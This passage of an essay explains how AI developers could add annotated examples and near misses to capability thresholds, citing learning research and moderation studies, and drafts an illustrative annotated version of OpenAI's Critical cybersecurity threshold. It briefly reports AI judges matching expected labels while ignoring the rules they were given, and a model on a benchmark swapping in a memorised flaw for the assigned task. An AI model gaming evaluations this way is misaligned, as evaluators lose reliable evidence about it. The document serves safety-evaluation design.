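This last step is the most useful one for drafters, because nothing in the original arch showed that the uprights must not touch. They did not touch, but they were also not wet or striped, and nobody could list every feature they lacked. Someone who defined an arch as two uprights supporting a crosspiece might not think about the gap until a colleague pushed the blocks together.

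A distant negative, meaning a case that differs from the arch in many ways at once, teaches much less. If the teacher had shown the program a toy horse, the program could not have determined which of the differences disqualified it. When a negative case differs from a positive one in *k* ways, 2^*k* − 1 combinations of differences could be the reason, so a single difference leaves one possible reason and five leave 31. An annotation can identify the right one, but a drafter who knows the reason can usually also construct a closer case. For a weapons threshold, the equivalent of the toy horse would be a chatbot with no knowledge of biology. Everyone would agree that it falls short, but the example would not show where the threshold lies.

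### How many examples are enough?

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study how few examples a helpful teacher needs. They assume a learner who discards every rule that doesn't fit the examples so far. The "teaching dimension" of a family of rules is the smallest number of well-chosen examples that is always enough to single out any one rule in the family.

The simplest family consists of rules that require certain features to be present. If a rule requires *r* features out of *n* candidates, the teacher needs *r* + 1 examples whenever *r* is less than *n*. One is a positive example that has the required features and no others. The rest are near misses, each lacking exactly one required feature. (If the rule requires all *n* features, the near misses are enough by themselves.)

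Suppose a threshold requires four features, A to D, out of ten that might matter. Each of the ten could be required or not, so the learner starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules.

| Features present in the example | Crosses the threshold? | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (no example yet) | | 1,024 |
| A, B, C, D | Yes | 16 |
| B, C, D | No | 8 |
| A, C, D | No | 4 |
| A, B, D | No | 2 |
| A, B, C | No | 1 |

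The positive example crosses the threshold without the other six features, so the rule cannot require any of them. Each near miss shows that the rule requires the missing feature, which halves the number of remaining rules. Four examples would not be enough. Without a positive example, the rule might require all ten features, and with only three negative examples, a rule that omits one of the four required features would still fit.

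By the same calculation, a negative example eliminates fewer rules when it lacks more of the required features. After the positive example, 16 rules remain. A near miss lacking one required feature leaves 8 of them, a case lacking two leaves 12, and a case lacking all four leaves 15.

The arch belongs to a larger family of rules because its rule also forbids something. With ten features that a rule can require, forbid or ignore, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. Goldman and Kearns prove that the teacher still needs only one more example, or *r* + 2 in all, again when *r* is less than *n*. The extra example is a second positive one, which keeps the four features that matter and reverses the other six. Drafters can do the same by writing two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature.

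These numbers are small only if we assume that the learner already knows the ten candidate features and knows that the rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. A written criterion can supply both. Without any such restriction, any grouping of the 1,024 cases could be the rule, and a learner who had seen 1,023 of them would still have no way to tell whether the rule covers the last.

Much milder doubts can also require many examples. Goldman and Kearns describe a learner who knows that the rule accepts either every case or every case but one. To prove that there is no exception, the teacher has to show every case, which takes 1,024 examples with ten features. If the learner knows from the start that there is exactly one exception, a single example of it is enough. One sentence of general text in a framework could therefore remove the need for about a thousand examples.

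Something similar happens when a model can meet a threshold by more than one route, as with OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. A rule with *k* alternative routes and a total of *ℓ* required features can be taught with at most *ℓ* + *k* examples. A threshold with one route of four features and another of three would need no more than nine. But this works only if the learner knows how many routes there are. A criterion can state that number, while examples can show that a second route exists but cannot rule out a third.

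The features in these results are also either present or absent, while "significantly" is a matter of degree. Goldman and Kearns do consider numerical limits, but the teacher has to show a negative example immediately outside each one. Drafters who knew their limit that precisely could write down the number, so this result doesn't help much with words like "significantly".

### Why readers take positive examples narrowly

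Goldman and Kearns treat every rule consistent with the examples as equally open, but people usually favour some over others. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) explains one reason, the size principle. Readers judge each possible meaning partly by how likely it makes the examples they have seen, and a narrow meaning makes each example it covers more likely than a broad meaning does.

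Imagine that a framework gives three positive examples, all of models that help people make dangerous viruses. One reader thinks the threshold covers only viruses, which account for 10 possible cases. Another thinks it covers all biological and chemical agents, which account for 40, including those 10. If the drafters drew each example at random from the cases they meant to cover, the chance of drawing these three is:

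- (1/10)³ = 1/1,000 on the narrow reading
- (1/40)³ = 1/64,000 on the broad reading

The examples therefore favour the narrow reading by 4³, or 64 to 1. A reader who began with no preference would end up about 98% confident that the threshold covers only viruses. A fourth virus would raise the odds to 256 to 1, so more examples of the same kind make the problem worse.

Much the same logic applies when courts read a general term narrowly because it follows a list of similar things. If Congress had meant its 1919 law to cover every self-propelled vehicle, it would have been a slight coincidence that all the vehicles it named travelled on land.

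The calculation assumes that the drafters picked their examples from the whole range they had in mind. If they chose viruses because two of them were virologists, the choice is not evidence of how far the threshold extends, and the odds don't change. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) reports that the effect of extra examples on people depends on such assumptions. Drafters could therefore weaken the inference by explaining how they chose their examples.

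A better remedy is to choose examples from across the range. One positive example involving a toxin would rule out the virus-only reading. A near miss can also widen the reading. If the drafters write that a model falls short because it gives novices no more information about a toxin than a search engine would, readers can infer that toxins count when a model provides more than that.

### Predicting mistakes from the examples

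If examples shape what people learn, a teacher should be able to predict learners' mistakes from the examples chosen. Tennyson, Woolley and Merrill tested this in 1972 by teaching students to recognise trochaic metre, a verse pattern in which a stressed syllable comes before an unstressed one. They varied how difficult the examples were, how much the positive examples differed in irrelevant features, and whether each positive example came with a non-example that had the same irrelevant features.

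They predicted three kinds of error:

- **Undergeneralisation**, or rejecting real cases, when students saw only easy examples.
- **Overgeneralisation**, or accepting false cases, when students saw difficult examples without matching non-examples.
- **Misconception**, or sorting by the wrong feature, when the positive examples shared something irrelevant and no matching non-example exposed it.

Students were expected to classify new verses correctly if they had seen varied positive examples, matched non-examples and a full range of difficulty. The results broadly followed the predictions.

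*Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task* (Tennyson, 1973) then tested the idea on 260 seventh-grade pupils from three school districts, who were learning to identify adverbs. Their errors also followed the predictions. In a second adverb task, Tennyson removed the non-examples from all six sets of teaching materials, and the pupils answered the final test at random.

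That result is worse than the size principle would suggest, since pupils who merely read the positive examples too narrowly would have made consistent mistakes. It may be partly because adverbs are hard for twelve-year-olds. An evaluator who has a framework's criterion is unlikely to resort to guessing, so the study is better evidence that non-examples matter than of how much they would add to a threshold. Athabasca University's *About this Exercise*, the notes to a teaching exercise, offers some support for the more specific advice to use near misses. It cites a 1980 study by Douglas Carnine in favour of pairing each example with a non-example that lacks only one critical feature.

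The same three errors can occur in a safety framework. If the only positive example is a model that designs a new pandemic virus unaided, evaluators may clear a model that does something less dramatic but still dangerous, such as guiding a novice through a series of difficult laboratory steps. If the framework has no near misses, they may flag a model for reciting a textbook. If every example involves a chatbot, they may look for conversation and overlook a model that operates equipment. The first and third errors could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while the second mainly wastes the developer's time and money, so a drafter with room for only a few examples should probably include an undramatic positive one.

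### Resemblance can override a known rule

Examples can also mislead people who know the rule. In 1991, the psychologists Scott Allen and Lee Brooks asked people to sort drawings of imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". An animal was a builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Participants knew this rule from the start and practised it on eight animals. They then saw eight new animals, each identical to one they had practised on except that spots had been added or removed.

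That change left half of the new animals in the same category and moved the other half into the opposite one, so that a builder now looked almost exactly like a familiar digger, or the reverse. The rule gave a clear answer for all eight, but people were slower or less accurate on the animals whose category had changed, apparently because they remembered how they had classified the similar animal they saw earlier.

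Allen's doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, reports that the misleading twins still caused errors when people concentrated on accuracy and took much longer to answer. Fewer than half of the participants considered resemblance to the earlier animals as a cause when asked afterwards to explain their errors. But participants usually noticed a mistake as soon as they had made it, so they had not abandoned the rule. The effect disappeared when Allen replaced the drawings with written lists of features.

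Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, suspected that part of the original result came from the experiment's design. The easiest animals, which had all three builder features or none, were never among the misleading twins. The misleading twins also took longer to check, because anyone checking the features in the rule's order always had to reach the third one. When they corrected both problems, the effect almost disappeared. Their 24 students made errors on 10% of the misleading twins and 6% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

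They then made the twins look more alike by altering the body shape instead of the spots. Twenty new students, who had the rule on a sheet of paper in front of them the whole time, made errors on 45% of the misleading twins and 3% of the others. Correct answers took about 2.3 seconds for the misleading twins and 1.6 seconds for the others. So the effect is real, but in these drawings it appeared only when the resemblance was very close.

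In these experiments the resemblance partly involved features that the rule mentioned, which might excuse the students. Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues removed that excuse in *Exemplar similarity and rule application* (2010) by varying resemblance only in features irrelevant to the rule. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) describes the procedure. People learned a simple rule with three required features, saw 12 rule-satisfying objects three times each, and then judged 96 new objects. Half of the new objects satisfied the rule and half did not, and half of each group resembled the earlier objects in irrelevant ways.

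People made few errors, between 5% and 9% on average, but they accepted valid objects faster when these resembled the earlier ones. Similarity to earlier objects still influenced them even when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. A computer model of the same task, by contrast, relied more on the rule once it received feedback.

Hahn and colleagues conclude that people cannot consciously control the effect. Allen's thesis gives some reason to doubt this, because his participants could set resemblance aside when it was misleading for nearly every item. Evaluators would rarely have such a clear sign that resemblance is misleading, since a model that closely resembles a published example will often belong on the same side of the threshold.

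### From imaginary animals to AI models

The counting results are matters of logic, so they apply to experts as much as to students. Drafters should build near misses that lack one required feature and positive examples that vary in everything irrelevant. With AI, it is difficult to list all the candidate features. Five examples are enough to settle a rule with four requirements only if the drafters thought of everything that might matter, and a new model can have a feature that nobody listed, as the robot arm did at the cookery school. The examples would still define the old rule, but someone would have to decide whether the new feature counts.

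Narrow reading probably carries over as well, given that judges do something very like it with statutes.

It is less clear whether resemblance would sway expert evaluators. The students had a couple of seconds per drawing and no reason to care about the answer. A company's evaluators have days or weeks, work mostly from written reports, and must give reasons that colleagues can challenge. Allen's result with written lists suggests that this format would protect them to some extent. (Accountants and content moderators, whom other researchers have tested, are closer to evaluators than students sorting cartoons are.)

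There are also reasons to expect some effect. When Thibaut and Gelaes split their animals into separate parts scattered across the screen, which should have encouraged students to check one feature at a time, the students still made errors on 32% of the misleading twins and 17% of the others. Besides working from lists, evaluators read transcripts and watch demonstrations, and a vivid transcript of a model coaching a novice may stick in the memory much as a distinctive drawing does.

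Experts' rules also leave more room for resemblance to influence judgment than the rule about builders did. Brooks and Hannah, in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, observe that experts' rules usually lack precise terms and a definite procedure, and argue that they work mainly by directing attention. In their five experiments, familiar-looking features influenced people more than new-looking features that satisfied the rule equally well. "Significantly help" is this kind of rule. An evaluator who has studied a published example about troubleshooting a cell culture might give more weight to a model that troubleshoots cell cultures than to one that helps as much in an unfamiliar way.

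An annotation may not fully correct for this. Teachers at the cookery school know from the annotation that the menu is irrelevant, but the people in the experiments by Hahn and colleagues also knew which features counted, and irrelevant ones still affected them. A developer could reduce the risk by having evaluators write down what they found for each feature named in the annotation before they compare the new model as a whole with any example. At the school, a teacher would write down how many beginners succeeded with the assistant and how many without it, and only then look at whether the trial resembled either of the two in the rule.

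## Do people and AI judges apply a standard better when given examples?

Researchers have also tested whether examples help accountants, content moderators and AI judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether something meets a standard. Their standards are more loosely worded than the ones given to the students who sorted cartoon animals, and closer to "significantly help".

The experiments measure either agreement, which is how often evaluators reach the same verdict, or correctness, which is how often the verdict is right. Low agreement rules out high correctness, because when two evaluators disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree in 30% of cases, at least 15% of their verdicts are wrong. But high agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Two evaluators who make their mistakes independently agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²)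 whether each is right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. An example that pushes every evaluator in the same direction can therefore raise agreement and lower correctness.

### Accountants and the pull of an example

Like capability thresholds, accounting standards use general terms, and companies apply them to their own affairs, where the answer can be worth a lot of money to them. Accounting standards also include many examples.

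Clor-Proell and Nelson (2007), in *Accounting Standards, Implementation Guidance, and Example-Based Reasoning*, tested how examples affect the decision to record revenue or an expense in the income statement. In the first experiment, business students read either an affirmative example, which described a transaction that belongs in the income statement, or a counterexample, which described one that does not. They then judged a new case involving either revenue or an expense. Students tended to follow the example they had read. When judging the same case, those who had read the affirmative example leaned towards recording the item, while those who had read the counterexample leaned against it.

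The second experiment used more experienced practitioners and added a group who read both examples. This group responded as if they had read only the affirmative example. If the two examples had balanced each other, the group's judgments should have fallen between those of the other groups.

This suggests that a near miss may not offset the influence of a positive example. Suppose the cookery school's teachers are judging the doubtful trial, in which 16 beginners succeed with the assistant and 10 without it. If they behave like the practitioners, they will lean towards deciding that the assistant has crossed the threshold, even with the near miss printed directly below the positive example. For a safety threshold, wrongly deciding that an assistant has crossed it is less dangerous than failing to notice that it has.

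The lean might reverse if a developer asked the question differently. The practitioners had to judge whether recording an item was appropriate, so the affirmative example illustrated a "yes". An evaluator who has to judge whether a model is safe to release without extra safeguards may treat the near miss as the "yes" example and lean towards release. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not vary the question, but a framework can easily avoid the risk by always asking whether the model crosses the threshold. A near miss might also be harder to overlook than an ordinary counterexample if only one fact is changed and that fact is clearly labelled.

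Some accounting standards include a kind of annotation called fact-weighting guidance, which tells readers whether particular facts about a transaction matter more than others. *Example-Based Reasoning and Fact-Weighting Guidance in Accounting Standards* (Capps, Koonce and White, 2017) tested whether this guidance stops the people who prepare a company's accounts from leaning towards an example that does not quite match their transaction. The guidance reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

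An earlier conference version, *Fact-Weighting Guidance and the Biasing Effect of Examples in Accounting Standards*, states more directly that some bias remained. Participants adjusted their judgments in the direction of the guidance, but they still gave too much weight to the facts their transaction shared with the example and consistently overestimated the chance that the transaction qualified for the same treatment.

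An annotation is therefore worth writing, but drafters shouldn't expect it to fully offset the influence of the example it explains. Capps and colleagues also found that preparers weren't fully aware of how the guidance affected them, so a developer would learn little by asking its evaluators whether an example had swayed them. It could learn more by giving two groups of evaluators the same test results but different examples, and comparing their verdicts.

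Accountants are probably the most similar to a developer's evaluators of all the people researchers have tested, because they apply vague professional standards to detailed facts. Colleagues who review a determination may catch a misplaced analogy, unless they have read the same example and favor the same conclusion.

### Past cases against written guidelines

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared the two methods more directly. Some people made decisions using written guidelines, and others used past decisions. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments posted there. Another 60 people, recruited through a survey platform, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. These raters were in two groups. Both groups had seen toxic content before, and one had also been targeted by it.

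In the guideline condition, participants read the relevant rules, ticked the ones they had applied and gave a verdict. In the case condition, software found the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new case, and participants marked each as a precedent or as not applicable. The recorded outcomes of the chosen precedents, rather than the participants themselves, then determined the verdict. Language models went through the same steps, considering one past case at a time.

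The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the verdicts were with cases than with guidelines.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Toxicity: had seen it, not a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: had seen it and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

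These are large gains in four of the five groups. The exception is AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators are lenient even in doubtful cases, which may leave less for precedents to clarify.

The gains for people seem to have depended on making the precedents binding. After marking the past cases, participants also gave their own verdict, which could depart from the precedents they had just chosen. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. In AmItheAsshole, by contrast, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines. Chen and Zhang compared each kind of verdict with the guidelines but did not compare the two kinds with each other, so the size of the binding effect is uncertain. They tested free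 verdicts only on people, because all the precedents together would not fit into a language model's prompt.

The accountants followed an example too closely, while the moderators gained little from cases they were free to ignore. These findings are compatible because an example can sway readers without making them more accurate. The accountants also had one or two examples chosen in advance, whereas the moderators had fifteen chosen for their similarity to the case they were judging.

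A framework would be closer to the accountants' position. Chen and Zhang simulated giving their participants fewer cases. With one or three, accuracy was erratic. It levelled off at around three cases in one group and five in another, but was still rising at ten for the Games community. When few cases were available, sometimes none of them had the right outcome, so even a perfect choice of precedents would have produced the wrong verdict. A developer is unlikely to have made enough determinations to build a large collection of precedents. If the few it had were binding, evaluators might have to follow the closest one even when it was too different from the case at hand.

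The study counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the group's own recorded decision, and the precedents came from the same records. The precedents therefore contained information about the group's habits that the guidelines lacked, which made some of the gain in accuracy almost inevitable. If a community's moderators had been removing harmless jokes for years, someone who followed the precedents would remove the next one and be counted as accurate.

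This standard is defensible for a Reddit community because its members decide what they will tolerate. But whether a model could help a novice make a weapon does not depend on what the developer thought of earlier models. A company that had wrongly cleared three models could repeat the mistake with a fourth and still be consistent with its binding precedents.

A threshold's drafters could write down their verdicts on twenty invented cases and keep them sealed as an independent answer key. One group of evaluators would judge the cases using the criterion alone, and another would use the criterion with a different set of annotated examples. Comparing each group's verdicts with the sealed ones would show whether examples help readers apply the threshold as the drafters intended, but not whether the drafters put the threshold in the right place. The experiment would also test a criterion and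 examples together, as an annotated threshold uses them. Chen and Zhang compared cases with guidelines but did not test the combination, although they think the two could complement each other.

### Better agreement without any examples

Drafters might not need examples if rewriting a criterion were enough to make evaluators agree. A study by He and colleagues tested this with AI judges. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic had published for Claude and had five language models judge whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

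The researchers first kept the rules unchanged and told all five models to interpret them using the same method. They tried twelve methods borrowed from legal practice, such as reading the words narrowly or reading them in light of their purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, across 5,000 conversations when they were given no method. Many methods reduced disagreement on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on a rule about wanting "solely" humanity's benefit.

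They then rewrote the rules. A single model judged each conversation under each of the twelve methods, as a stand-in for twelve reasonable readers. If a share *p* of these readers finds that a reply complies, their disagreement is the Shannon entropy:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The result is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split six to six. A single dissenter gives about 0.41.

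In one version of the procedure, a second model saw three conversations that had divided the readers and wrote ten new wordings of the rule. The researchers kept the wording that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In the other version, they trained a model to rewrite rules, rewarding it for agreement among the readers and for staying close to the original text. These are the average entropies over 5,000 conversations that played no part in the rewriting:

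| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Best rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The original rule on threats to humanity produced as much disagreement as having one dissenter in every conversation. The rewritten rule produced as much as having one dissenter in about 8% of conversations and none in the rest.

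The difficult conversations showed where readers disagreed, and a model reworded the rules in response, but the finished rules did not include the conversations. This is a good argument for using examples to draft a threshold, even if the published version contains only a criterion. He et al. did not test whether keeping the conversations beside the new wording would have reduced disagreement further.

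Some of the agreement probably came from the rewritten rules requiring less of a response. The original privacy rule required a response to "respect everyone's privacy", among other things, while the rewrite requires it not to "infringe upon" anyone's privacy. Readers could disagree about whether a response that converts a recipe to metric units respects everyone's privacy, but it clearly doesn't infringe upon anyone's. Similarly, one wording of the torture rule requires a response to oppose torture, while the other only forbids promoting or condoning it.

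Drafters could make a capability threshold clearer in the same way, but the consequences would be worse. If they replaced "significantly help a novice" with "carry out every step for a novice", evaluators would nearly always agree, but most dangerous models would fall below the threshold. In the study by He and colleagues, seven people compared the old and new rules, and the researchers chose rewrites in which most of the seven saw no substantial change of meaning. The researchers still warn that consistent judgments may not match what the rulemaker intended.

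Their averages also cover thousands of everyday conversations, most of them easy to judge under the new wording. A threshold decision concerns one model, usually a difficult one to judge, because easy cases don't need a committee. Readers could agree on almost all cases under a rule and still split evenly on the only one that matters that year.

### AI judges with human judgments and examples

In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), AI judges had to decide whether an assistant's reply leaked private information or omitted something it should have included. When they could see how people had annotated responses to the same prompt, every pair of judges agreed more often, and their verdicts came closer to labels the researchers had carefully assigned.

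The paper measures this closeness with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than guessing, and 1 means a perfect match. As the judges saw more human annotations, their average kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.54 to 0.59 on leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 to 0.47 on omissions. If guessing would produce a match half the time, matches on leaks rose from about 73% to 80% of verdicts.

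The test was small, with 30 items and two replies to each. The annotations were also about the same prompt the judges were considering, so they were more like colleagues' opinions on that case than worked examples from earlier cases. The equivalent in a threshold determination would be outside assessments of the new model, which would be useful but could not be included in the framework in advance.

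Ordinary examples in a prompt have helped less consistently. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared prompts with and without examples in 75 settings (five model sizes, three ways of reasoning and five datasets). The models predicted how human annotators would split over a text. Examples significantly improved the predictions on two datasets and significantly worsened them on two others. Predicting a split is a different task from reaching a verdict, but the result is a reason not to assume that examples are harmless.

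An AI judge can also give the expected answers while ignoring the definition it was given. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that a model's agreement with human labels does not reveal whether it followed the supplied rules. The paper tests this by creating conflicts between labels, definitions and examples. For example, a researcher might attach the definition of a threat to the label "insult" and add examples that follow either the new definition or the ordinary meaning. A judge that relies on what "insult" usually means would do well in a normal test and badly in this one. The paper also cites earlier work in which models followed supplied definitions inconsistently.

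An AI judge could match all of a developer's past determinations by relying on an everyday sense of "meaningful assistance", without using the 2021 baseline. The developer could test for this by changing the baseline to 2025 in the prompt. If the verdicts on borderline models stayed the same, the judge was probably not using the baseline.

The prompt in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) resembles an annotated near miss. It states a rule's purpose and boundary, then gives one correctly labelled sample and one that an annotator got wrong, with the reason for the error. The model must compare the new item with both samples before deciding. The second sample differs from a near miss because it shows a mistake in applying the rule. Threshold drafters could use both near misses and examples of such mistakes. For instance, Anthropic's staff answered the wrong question about the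 entry-level researcher, and an example describing their misreading could have warned the next group.

Examples can also influence people who produce material for others to judge. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) studied the instructions for 14 language datasets written by paid online workers. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one dominant pattern, usually a phrase of two to four words. Workers can easily notice and repeat such a pattern, which makes the data narrower than the task the dataset's creators intended.

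Evaluators design many of the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If all the examples in a biology threshold involve troubleshooting cell cultures, test designers may simply write more troubleshooting questions. The committee could then have no test results showing that a model helps novices in some other way.

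## What would an annotated threshold look like?

No AI developer appears to have published a capability threshold with a full set of annotated examples. But OpenAI has publicly explained why one model reached its Critical level for cybersecurity and why others did not, and a drafter could find much of the necessary material in those explanations. The annotated version below is an illustration and has not been adopted by OpenAI.

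### Splitting the criterion

OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, with tools, can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is that the model can plan and carry out a whole cyberattack against hardened targets, using a novel strategy, when given only a general goal.

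The first condition has three elements, and a model must have all of them:

- working exploits of all severities (E)
- many hardened critical systems (S)
- no human intervention (H)

If N stands for the second condition, a model is Critical when (E ∧ S ∧ H) ∨ N. The "or" makes near misses harder to write than positive examples, because a near miss has to fail both conditions while a positive example has to meet only one. A drafter who removes one element from the first condition must also make sure that N is false.

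### The evidence on three models

The positive example is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical. It judged the model Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

The most direct evidence, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), comes from long tests on real software. Company experts had Astra try to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

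Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench looks more impressive than these results but deserves less weight. The benchmark tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 published flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had seen some of the material in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, on which Astra's success rate was 31.5%.

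Contamination need not explain the whole gap, because the original benchmark gave credit for partial progress and combined five attempts at each flaw. Both versions also start from flaws that somebody had already found, while the threshold concerns unknown ones. (Astra did find and use two unknown flaws while taking the new test.)

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in July, is the closest example of a model that falls short of the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model researched widely used, hardened software, including browsers, for days at a time and found credible flaws and parts of exploits. But it produced no working exploit of critical severity for any of the tested projects in their standard configurations. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more effort and how to turn a crash into something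 an attacker could use. Elsewhere, OpenAI limited the finding to "the conditions tested".

GPT-5.3-Codex, from February, is a negative example further from the threshold. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that it completed none of a set of realistic multi-stage attack scenarios. The model scored 86% on short network tasks and 72% on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws. In the longer scenarios, it lost track of the attack between stages and did not adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

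### The illustrative entries

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (July release) | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Built working exploits for unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system | Found flaws and parts of exploits in hardened software, but built no working exploit of critical severity | Did well on short tasks but completed no attack scenario with several stages |
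| Verdict | Crosses | Does not cross | Does not cross |
| Deciding element | E, S and H together, with two systems accepted as evidence of "many" | E is missing | None isolated; the model could not link the stages of an attack |
| Weight of other facts | Score on published flaws: little. Hours taken: none | Skill at finding flaws: not enough alone. Days of sustained work: not enough alone | Scores on short tasks: little |
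| Test conditions | Source code, standard tools and web access; up to 64 subordinate agents; experts barred from steering | Source code and many parallel lines of work; supervised campaigns | Web search; up to 1,000 uses of tools in each run |
| Baseline date | Software as it stood by 1 September 2026 | Software as it stood by 9 July 2026 | Test scenarios as they stood in early 2026 |

The facts, verdicts, test conditions and the deciding element for Sol come from published documents. OpenAI did not go through the elements one by one for Astra, and it did not publish weights, so those cells are guesses at what it might have written.

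The annotated threshold includes a baseline date because what counts as "hardened" changes as software makers fix flaws and add protections. Unlike its biological threshold, OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold has no baseline year. Without a date, an evaluator in 2028 could decide that a model meets the threshold even if it can break only software from 2026, which may be easy to attack by then.

The entry for GPT-5.6 Sol specifies the July release because OpenAI released an updated model under the same name in August. OpenAI gave the update to ChatGPT users and kept the July version in its coding product. It rated both versions High, but test results for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

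Results for the same model name can also vary with the test. In July, Irregular credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving 19 of 197 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, about 10%. In September, for the comparison with Astra, it credited Sol with solving 34 of 226, or 15%. The challenges, the software around the model or the model version may have changed, and a reader couldn't tell this from an entry that gave only a percentage.

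### What the entries leave open

The cell that accepts two systems as "many" is awkward, because few people would call two of anything many. OpenAI's framework describes the associated danger as exploits "for all software", and the 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the Critical threshold sounds "extremely high". Both descriptions fit a large number of systems better than they fit one browser and one operating system.

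OpenAI may have treated the two systems as a sample. If a model can break a share *p* of comparable systems, the chance that it breaks two chosen at random is *p*². For *p* = 0.22, that is about 5%, so breaking both is fairly strong evidence that the model can break more than a fifth of such systems. A fifth of the world's hardened systems could well be "many". But the inference fails if the testers picked targets that looked breakable or left out unsuccessful attempts. An annotation that relied on this inference would need to include how many systems the model attacked and how the testers chose them.

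Other results could raise the count, depending on whether the systems involved were hardened and critical. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. In OpenAI's own tests, the model broke 10 of 22 software components resembling parts of the company's internal systems. Browsers are on billions of devices, but a drafter who had power stations in mind might not call them critical systems.

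The term "hardened" is also ambiguous. OpenAI describes both of its main targets as hardened, yet reports in the same document that Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets". These statements can both be true if "hardened" means having the protections a product normally ships with and "fully hardened" means having more. The browser test nearly provides an example of the lower limit for "hardened". After 29 hours Astra had broken a version without some of the usual protections, and OpenAI's experts asked it to try again on the official release. They evidently wanted more than the first success, but OpenAI did not state whether that success alone would have counted.

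The same episode also makes it unclear whether the model acted without human intervention. A person noticed the missing protections and gave the model a new instruction. On a strict reading, this was an intervention between the first exploit and the one that mattered, but on a looser reading, people set two tasks and the model did each alone. OpenAI's 1 September summary of the finding, repeated in its *Safety overview* (2026), refers to work "without a person guiding each step". That phrase would cover a model whose user guides every third step, which the framework's wording seems to exclude.

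The published cases help settle what the disputed phrase "of all severity levels" means. OpenAI placed Sol below Critical because it had produced no working exploit of critical severity, even though Irregular had used Sol to find serious unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a mobile operating system. This reasoning favours the reading that a model must produce even the most severe exploits to reach Critical, at least if those products were hardened. Readers can work this out only by comparing the framework with a system card published fifteen months later. An annotated example would put the answer beside the phrase.

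Earlier reasoning about the High threshold suggests that the text may be missing an element altogether. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI explained that the severely harmful cyber incidents it had studied all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack end to end, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough.

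This is one of the fullest negative examples on record, since OpenAI named the deciding element and described the limits of each test, such as simulated networks with no active defences that might disrupt the model. But the High threshold does not mention consistency. Someone applying the Critical threshold might wonder whether consistency matters there too, or whether one working browser exploit is enough. The entry for Astra needs a line answering this, which only OpenAI can supply.

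### Near misses that have to be invented

Astra and Sol are similar but differ in more than one respect. Astra built working exploits, while Sol did not. Astra's supervisors also had orders not to influence its research, while OpenAI describes Sol's campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time". Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether Astra would still have crossed the threshold with as much direction as Sol received. GPT-5.3-Codex rules out very little because it differs from Astra in so many ways, like the toy horse in the lesson about arches.

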